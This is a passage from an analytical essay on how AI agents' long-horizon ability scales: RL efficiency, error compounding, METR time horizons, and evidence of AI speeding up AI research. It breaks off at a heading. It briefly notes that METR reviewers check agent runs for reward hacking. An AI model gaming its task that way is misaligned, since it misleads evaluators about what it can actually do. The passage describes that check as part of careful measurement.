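In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information models can learn from in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, each token provides at most about 16 bits early on, and about 3 bits once the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, an attempt that can only succeed or fail provides at most one bit, however long it is. Ord assumes attempts of over 10,000 tokens for early reasoning models and about a million for agents on the hardest tasks they could manage in 2025. He estimates that switching from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

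A full bit is also the best case. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result carries

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

which is 1 at p = 50%, about 0.14 at 2% and about 0.08 at 99%. An agent that already succeeds 99% of the time therefore learns little from another attempt, although unsupervised work often requires reliability at least that high.

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected a typical attempt to reach 500,000 tokens within a year, which would cost $7.50 at $15 per million tokens. A group of 64 attempts at a task would then cost $480, and using the task in five training runs would cost $2,400. By Ord's reasoning, each $7.50 attempt provides at most one bit of information.

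Ord points out that these are limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are worth more than others. Knowing whether a program works, for example, is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Graders can also give partial credit, which adds information. He suspects that the shortage mainly limits breadth: reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they are trained on but adds little elsewhere, whereas pretraining improved thousands of skills that nobody had targeted.

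*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord's companion analysis of OpenAI's reasoning models, found that matching the gain from 100 times more compute when a model is used typically took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Laboratories could make such large increases only because they had started with almost no reinforcement learning compute. Ord concluded that most further gains would have to come from using more compute each time someone uses a model.

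Ryan Greenblatt questioned part of this in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* in February 2026. Agents use more tokens than before partly because they now complete larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. Greenblatt concluded that most recent progress probably does not come from an unsustainable rise in spending per task. His reply does not challenge Ord's point about information, but it weakens the argument that rising bills mean a limit is near. The commercial question is whether an agent is cheaper than a person on the same task.

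### How errors compound, and what repair changes

Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. In the simple model from the hotel example, with independent steps and no repairs, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

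H = ln s / ln p

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at even odds | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete tasks about ten times longer at the same success rate. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% cuts errors by that much, but it adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps. Progress on short tests can therefore appear to stall while agents become able to complete much longer tasks.

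An agent that repairs its mistakes does better than the table suggests. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, and the agent catches and fixes a share c of its errors before they do damage. Only the remaining errors count, so the length at even odds becomes roughly

H ≈ ln 2 / [ε(1 − c)]

With a 1% error rate and nine in ten errors repaired, the agent again has an even chance of finishing a task of about 693 steps. Learning to repair nine errors in ten therefore helps as much as making a tenth as many. If each repair takes ten extra steps, the whole task grows by only about a tenth. But the agent must be able to detect the error and undo it. In the discount example, a failing test lets it do both. An agent that emails the wrong price to a thousand customers may get no error message, and it can't take the emails back.

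A model's early mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning, and nearly every model got the first turn right. But without step-by-step reasoning, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs by turn 15. When the researchers put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, models made more errors later. Larger models handled long records better but were just as prone to be misled by errors in them.

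Reasoning models did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained them to succeed at the task rather than continue the text in the most likely way. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six when they answered without reasoning. Sums are far simpler than real agentic work, which involves many possible actions and often more than one good plan.

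*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need fitted the results on real tasks well. Ord changed his mind in February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate fell as agents got further into a task, and fell even faster for people. A natural interpretation is that an agent gets better at a task as it works on it.

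Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this kind of data cannot support that conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% chance of failure at every step and the other half have a 5% chance. The average failure rate per step starts at 3%. It drops to about 1.5% after 50 steps because most of the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, even though no task has become easier.

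Zhao also tested whether the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. Each step was a small sum that used the previous answer. In the first experiment, the model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. With the model gpt-oss-20b and tasks twice as long, the gap was 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, most of the extra errors came in the last six of the 24 shared steps. Both models are fairly small and open, so the effect may be smaller in frontier agents. Still, some steps became harder when they were part of a longer task, so multiplying per-step success rates from short tasks can overestimate success on long ones.

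### The supply of practice environments

Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, had called for agents to get more varied practice. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), they compared reinforcement learning with language modelling before GPT-3, when researchers trained a model separately for each narrow task. They estimated that agents would need to practise in thousands of environments to get past this stage.

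Barnett and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to estimate how many tasks larger training runs would need. The model trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person about six years of continuous work. To use a thousand times as much compute in the same way, a laboratory would need tasks worth about 6,000 years of human work. Barnett and colleagues rounded this to 10,000 years, and they say that making Windows Server 2008 or the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* took roughly that much work.

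Nobody could write that many tasks from scratch, so they proposed "replication training", in which the agent receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to build one that behaves identically. The agent's work can be checked against the original program, and the internet has a great many programs to use as tasks. To reproduce 10,000 lines of code exactly, an agent must also notice its early mistakes and recover from them. They conceded that good tests would still take a lot of engineering, that exact copying is rare in ordinary software work, and that the method probably would not teach high-level management.

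Two months later they predicted that laboratories would move away from automatically generated tasks, because poor tasks waste expensive compute. But researchers have since had some success with generated tasks. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a way to make existing tasks harder automatically by adding prerequisite work. On the benchmark Claw-Eval-Live, this cut Claude Opus 5's success rate from 86.67% to 28.57%. Models trained on recorded solutions to the harder tasks did better than those trained on the originals in all nine comparisons. Microsoft's researchers instead built just twelve detailed practice worlds for *Echoverse*, which trains agents to operate a computer. Two of these worlds each give practice with a single awkward control, such as a date picker.

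### Whether skills transfer

More environments will produce general agency only if practice in some of them improves performance in others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that researchers had mostly tested agents on tasks similar to those they trained on. Several other studies from 2026 tried something further afield:

- *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained a model on about 2,000 tasks in synthetic environments where it had to call software tools. Its scores on two outside tests of tool use rose by 7.8 and 9.8 percentage points.
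- *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained small models to search for information in fictional worlds, so that they couldn't rely on remembered facts. They scored as well in new fictional worlds as in the one they had practised in.
- *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used one language model to simulate the environment in which another practised. Practice in 4,000 simulated environments raised scores on two tests of the real thing from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. With a different model as the simulator, the first score rose by only 1.3 points and the second didn't rise at all.
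- *Connect the Dots* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on sequences of tasks and found some improvement in kinds of environment that were absent from training.

The skills clearly transfer, but not very far. A model that learns to call tools in one setting calls them better in another, and one that learns to search can do so in an unfamiliar environment. None of these experiments tested whether practice at checkable tasks makes an agent better at work that nobody can check. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees, the head of an environment company, said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities, which fits Ord's guess about breadth. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that transfer depended largely on how much information an environment presents and how much planning it requires. If so, training on ten thousand similar coding tasks may produce less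 general agency than training on a smaller, more varied set.

### Spending more tokens

Once an agent is trained, a user can still improve its results by letting it work for longer. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), studied this in two sets of agentic tasks. A full evaluation covered 107 tasks, with five runs of each and up to 50 million tokens per run. The overall success rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens T that an agent could spend in one continuous run:

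success rate ≈ a + b log₁₀ T

Each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of percentage points. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens requires an extra 9 million, and the next equal gain requires an extra 90 million.

Jorgensen and colleagues found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies little from run to run on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of success on that task climbs from low to high over a fairly narrow range of token counts. Success across many tasks can still rise in a straight line when the climbs occur at different token counts. Because each climb is narrow, ten separate runs of 1 million tokens will probably all fail at a task that takes about 10 million, while one run of 10 million could succeed.

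The line describes existing models and does not show what a new one will do. Newer models solved tasks that were hard to predict from older models' results.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a related study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that the benefit of a higher token limit depends heavily on the task. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, though the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test that evaluators already ran with large budgets, nearly doubling the limit added only 0.3 points. Letting models submit more than one answer helped on all five benchmarks where the researchers measured it, adding 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro.

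The researchers counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct. Someone who has to pick one answer without knowing which is right would often score lower. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 points without it. Checking answers automatically therefore helps when models are in use as well as in training.

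A large token budget is also different from a long run. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, coding runs that used more tokens did not succeed more often, probably because agents that get stuck keep using tokens.

### Adding more agents

Another way to spend compute is to divide a task among several agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared 180 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used models from three companies and four benchmarks: financial analysis, web research, office tasks and planning in a game. A single agent competed against four kinds of team:

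- independent agents whose results the system simply combined
- a centralised team in which one agent directed the others and reviewed their work
- a decentralised team whose members exchanged messages
- a hybrid of the centralised and decentralised teams

Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total token budget, so a team could not win just by spending more.

The centralised team did 80.9% better than the single agent at financial analysis, where members could work on separate parts of a question. On web research, the decentralised team did 9.2% better than the single agent. In the planning game, where each move depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. These are relative changes, so a fall from 50 to 25 counts as 50%. Team members split the token budget, so each had fewer tokens, and they had to compress what they knew into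 messages.

The researchers also measured how much teams amplified errors compared with a single agent. Independent agents amplified them 17.2-fold, because each agent's work went into the result unchecked. Central review held this to 4.4-fold. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding others tended to help little or make results worse.

The researchers' statistical model used features of a task to predict the best arrangement, and it was right for 87% of combinations it had not seen. But it explained only about half of the variation in performance, and the 45% threshold comes from 2025 models. The difficulty of dividing sequential tasks seems more likely to last, because if step 40 depends on step 39, a second agent has nothing to do until the first has finished.

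### Agency against the three conditions

Games, language and mathematics had abundant data or practice, an easy way to check success, and a way to use rapidly growing compute. Agents have abundant practice only where someone builds the tasks and environments for it. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, about $20,000 for a replica of a simple website and perhaps $300,000 for a replica of a complex product such as Slack. The leading laboratories can afford this. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and OpenAI's research compute is projected to cost around $19 billion in 2026. Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control as a harder problem than cost, because companies struggle to supervise the growing number of people who write tasks.

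Agentic tasks differ more on the second condition. A program can run tests on code, compare a spreadsheet with a reference copy or confirm that an agent found the cheapest flat for certain dates. But the result of choosing which product to build may take a year to appear and may depend on much else.

Laboratories can put more compute into training agents, but how much of it helps depends on the other two conditions. Without new environments, extra compute goes to tasks the model has already mastered, which teach it almost nothing. Agency in software thus resembles mathematics at the time of o1, when models sometimes succeeded, programs could check the answers and laboratories had barely begun to scale up the training. Office work done through standard software is likely to follow as companies build copies of that software for agents to practice in. Nobody has yet built a practice environment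 that can reliably check how well a model manages people or runs a long project.

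## Task length as a common measure, and what it shows

Comparing software agents with office agents or self-driving cars requires a common scale. Percentage scores don't provide one, because 70% means something different on every test and the best models eventually score near the maximum. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed using human time instead. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

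In the post announcing the measure, METR explained that it chose task length because agents seemed to fail more often from being unable to string many steps together than from lacking the knowledge for a single step. The time experts needed for a task also strongly predicted whether a model would complete it. Where that relationship holds, the time horizon comes close to measuring agency directly.

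### How METR calculates a time horizon

The experts whom METR hires to time its tasks have about five years of experience on average. They try to finish each task as fast as they can, with much the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of very slow attempts. The agent then tries each task six times, reviewers look for reward hacking, and METR fits this curve to the results:

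P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β log₂(h / t)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person and *h* is the model's time horizon. When the two are equal, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β.

On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. At twice the horizon, x = −0.6 and the chance of success falls to about 35%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which requires 0.6 × log₂(h / t) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, or h / t ≈ 5. The 80% horizon is therefore about one fifth of the 50% horizon.

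| Success rate | Task length relative to the 50% horizon | For a model with a 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | the same | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 times shorter | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 13 times shorter | 76 minutes |
| 99% | 200 times shorter | 5 minutes |

The 80% row roughly agrees with the two to three hours that 80,000 Hours reported for the best models of September 2026. The 99% row is an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The extrapolated value also depends on the curve used. If errors compounded at a constant rate, the 99% horizon would be about 70 times shorter than the 50% horizon, rather than 200 times.

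METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its measurements, corrects several common misreadings. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knows the code would often need less time. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for two hours.

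A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, some of which a model may complete every time and others never. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks a model reliably completes can therefore delegate some work well before the average success rate looks high enough.

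METR also requires a task to be a single piece of work that can't easily be split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, and searching ten million words for a few facts doesn't count as a long task either. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### Nine benchmarks compared in July 2025

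The original tasks all came from software and research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the measure to nine existing benchmarks, using published scores instead of new experiments. Where scores were broken down by task or difficulty level, METR estimated both the horizon and the slope. Where it had only an overall percentage, it assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. It also adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests.

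| Domain | Time horizon of the best models | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Separate method | About 0.6 doublings a year |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not estimated |

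Computer use was far behind software, but it was improving about as fast. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks may have been part of the problem. The OSWorld paper, which tested models on operating a desktop computer from screenshots, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to them. They probably do not explain the similarly short horizon on WebArena, where models could read the structure of a web page as text.

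Self-driving improved much more slowly, at 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, performance grows about 1.5-fold a year and takes five and a half years to improve tenfold, while a domain that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and improves tenfold in 13 months. METR estimated the driving trend from the time between failures, which suits a task with no fixed end but makes the comparison with the other domains less exact.

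Video did not fit the scale. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slope would suggest a horizon of over 1,000 minutes, but this would mean very little because a person who can skip through an hour of video may answer a question about it in a minute, and the number of steps needed does not grow with the video's length.

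METR checked whether long stretches of irrelevant footage were obscuring a link between video length and success. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video is needed for the answer. The length of the relevant part made little or no difference to success. Price was also a poor measure of difficulty. On a test built from paid freelance programming jobs, o1 did not do significantly worse on the more expensive jobs. The time a task takes a person is a good measure of difficulty only where longer tasks contain more steps that depend on each other.

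In every domain where METR could estimate a trend, the growth in task length was consistent with an exponential or slightly faster trend. If two domains grow at the same exponential rate, the one that starts behind stays behind by the same number of months. On the 2025 figures, computer use would have followed software after about two years, while driving would have fallen further behind each year.

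There are several reasons not to lean too hard on that projection:

- METR had no data on management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.
- Only computer use represented domains with short horizons, so the comparison could not establish whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.
- Many benchmarks lacked recorded human times, and METR had to estimate them. Some horizons also lay outside the range of task lengths in the benchmark.
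- Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train models on similar ones. Researchers may also choose to build benchmarks in domains where they expect progress soon.

The table also combines different abilities. A hard science question may take an expert an hour of recalling and connecting obscure facts, whereas an hour of debugging is spent taking actions and dealing with their consequences. An hour-long horizon on GPQA Diamond is therefore much weaker evidence of agency than of knowledge and reasoning. METR found that among the strongest models, success on GPQA Diamond hardly depended on how long the questions took people.

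### The software record in 2026

In its first analysis, METR estimated that the horizon for software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks, up from 170. The number of tasks that would take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The new task set moved the estimates for older and newer models in opposite directions.

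| Model | Horizon on the old tasks | Horizon on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make growth look faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, mostly because METR had changed the mix of tasks. The trend is real, but its measured speed depends partly on which tasks the testers include.

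Human completion times were least certain for the longest tasks. METR had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks that lasted eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under three hours to about twelve.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made her forecast for 2026 that same month. She expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below roughly 40. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, two and a half months after the release of Opus 4.5, which had reached about five. The interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra put more weight on the individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 completed 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.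 She raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. Cotra wondered whether the idea of a time horizon would itself stop working at such lengths. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but a month of programming splits fairly naturally into parts, and a project of several person-years nearly always does. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, and other agents could divide the work and keep good records, a team of them might make progress on projects of any size.

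Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A METR colleague of hers proposed measuring how long a task takes a whole team, arguing that work a large team can't speed up is harder in a more fundamental way. By that measure, much of the difference between a week-long and a year-long software project might disappear.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. The paper estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9 months). A naive extrapolation reaches 200-hour tasks, or five working weeks, in July 2027.

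The interval is wide. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, while the ends of the interval mean about fiftyfold and a little over fivefold. If the central rate reaches 200 hours in July 2027, it implies roughly 40 hours in November 2026. From there, the fastest rate in the interval would reach 200 hours in about April 2027 and the slowest in about October. The 40 hours is near the top of the range Cotra thought likely in January and well below her revised guess, though METR had changed the tasks in between.

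A reanalysis of METR's data suggests that the growth rate of its time horizons is more reliable than their absolute lengths. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time.

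An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR assigned its strongest experts to its hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the newest models would have longer horizons than METR reports. The reanalysis could not test for this because METR had not released the necessary data. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

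### Judgement and slow feedback

Kinniment and colleagues also found that models had weaker judgement where feedback is slow or unclear. They included some tasks of this kind because AI researchers have to decide which questions are worth studying long before an experiment can show whether they chose well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

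Models are also improving at designing tests. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A design can presumably clear the bar without being one that METR would want to use. Two ratings a year apart are not enough to estimate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

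Earlier results follow the same pattern. In mid-2026, METR (2026) found that agents inside AI companies could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. These projects included rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws and making code run faster. The agents were significantly weaker when a task required strategic judgement or an understanding of what an opponent might do.

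Epoch AI examined several measures of AI capability and found that progress had accelerated on three, which concentrate on programming and mathematics. Progress did not accelerate on another measure, a machine-learning test in which models had no external tools, but the test covered too short a period before reasoning models to be conclusive. Narayanan's explanation is that AI improves first where a program can check the work, and both findings fit this better than they fit a general growth in agency.

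An agent can therefore have a long time horizon on tasks that can be checked automatically and still do poorly on an afternoon's work that only an expert can assess. METR has measured part of this difference. Agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

### What happens to real research tasks

AI companies have begun to publish figures on the work their own staff delegate to AI, which is a harder test than a benchmark. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

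Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave a more detailed account of where agents succeed and fail. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports, OpenAI estimated how often agents finish delegated research tasks without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
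| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The models improved over this period, but the tasks also changed, so part of the increase may come from researchers learning which jobs to give them. The averages also hide big differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved checking on a training run but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. Both are technical work in the same company, so task length alone can't explain the difference.

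METR's formula allows a rough comparison between these figures and results on its own test suite. The odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose 2.9-fold between March and October. With a slope of 0.6, that corresponds to 1.75 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one every four months. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the same calculation gives a doubling every 3.3 months. If the changing mix of tasks had no effect, the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew about as fast as the horizon on METR's tests. But the horizon on OpenAI's work reached only about two and a half hours in October, when METR's trend was at roughly 40 hours. That sixteenfold gap is four doublings, or a little over a year of growth at either rate.

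The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, considers the gap much more serious. Naam compares 80% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. A projection from Epoch AI's general capabilities index put the best model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The gap also widened between June and October, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the projections.

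Some of Naam's ratio comes from the projection. OpenAI's 12 minutes is 10 to 15 times shorter than the two to three hours that 80,000 Hours reported for METR's actual tests, and that is close to the gap at 50%. But 12 minutes is surprisingly low for a company that had announced an automated research intern, and it is probably more relevant than the 46% to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

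Real work may also contain tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a mistaken request or missing access to a file. Suppose that 15% of tasks fail this way and the rest follow METR's curve. To succeed 80% of the time overall, an agent must complete 94% of the possible tasks. Its 80% horizon is then about 16 times shorter than its 50% horizon, compared with five times on a benchmark without impossible tasks. OpenAI's two figures, about two and a half hours and 12 minutes, differ by a factor of about 12. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the low reliability. An employer would still have to deal with those failures, and a good human researcher would often notice the missing file and ask for it.

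OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite the failures. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. Each day, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, eleven times as long as before. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents.

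None of these figures measures the quality of the results. Researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas the study sampled, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

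### How far agents speed up AI research

Agents that are useful to AI researchers could also speed up progress in long context, multimodality and robotics. METR studied how much this was already happening at Anthropic, with unusual access to internal data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

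The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains, the public models could be read as a single jump in the spring of 2026 with ordinary progress before and after it. The more recent internal models make that reading hard to sustain, and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI, recursive self-improvement, means AI improving AI with ever less human help.)

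METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) quote METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. They take this to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2^0.8.

Attributing the acceleration to AI is the weakest step. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and more computing power or better ideas from people could also have raised the pace. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of it. METR acknowledged that much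 of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The index also consists of clearly defined tasks, the kind at which agents improve fastest.

Still, the finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Lifland and colleagues sharply shortened their forecasts in response. Separate figures from Anthropic are consistent with the finding. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" here means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude provided some of the ratings behind the figure.

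Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work that researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, derives the difference in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If agents speed up only the algorithms, these must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the measured speed-up is uncertain.
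2. Better algorithms need both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much effective labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers at Anthropic now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

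The growth rates from 80,000 Hours give a similar result for the first step. Effective compute grows twelvefold a year at those rates, and doubling that growth on a logarithmic scale makes it 144-fold. If compute still grew fourfold, algorithms would have to contribute 36-fold instead of threefold, which is about 3.3 times as fast on the same scale.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, close to Cotra's guess, but people may not be good at estimating how long their work would have taken without help. The calculation is also sensitive to its second step. If labour matters less than experiments, the observed acceleration would have required an even larger speed-up in labour, which might be a reason to doubt that AI caused so much of it.

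The same step suggests that agents will not speed up every domain equally. When labour and experiments matter equally, ten times as much labour makes research about 3.2 times as fast (10^0.5). In a domain where labour has a weight of only 0.2, because progress depends mostly on slow or costly experiments, it makes research about 1.6 times as fast (10^0.2). Research on long context is largely writing code and training models, and much of it can run inside a data centre. Robotics also needs machines that move at ordinary speed in the physical world, so faster AI research could bring robotics closer to being solved and still leave it further behind the other domains.

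## The argument that scaling would not produce long-horizon agency

The growth in time horizons had serious critics from the start. In 2025 three AI safety researchers, Thane Ruthenis, Steven Byrnes and Cole Wyeth, argued on the forum LessWrong that language models were acquiring real agency much more slowly than their test scores suggested, or not at all. Their arguments lead to different predictions, and the evidence since then has supported some more than others.

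### Three reasons to expect a limit

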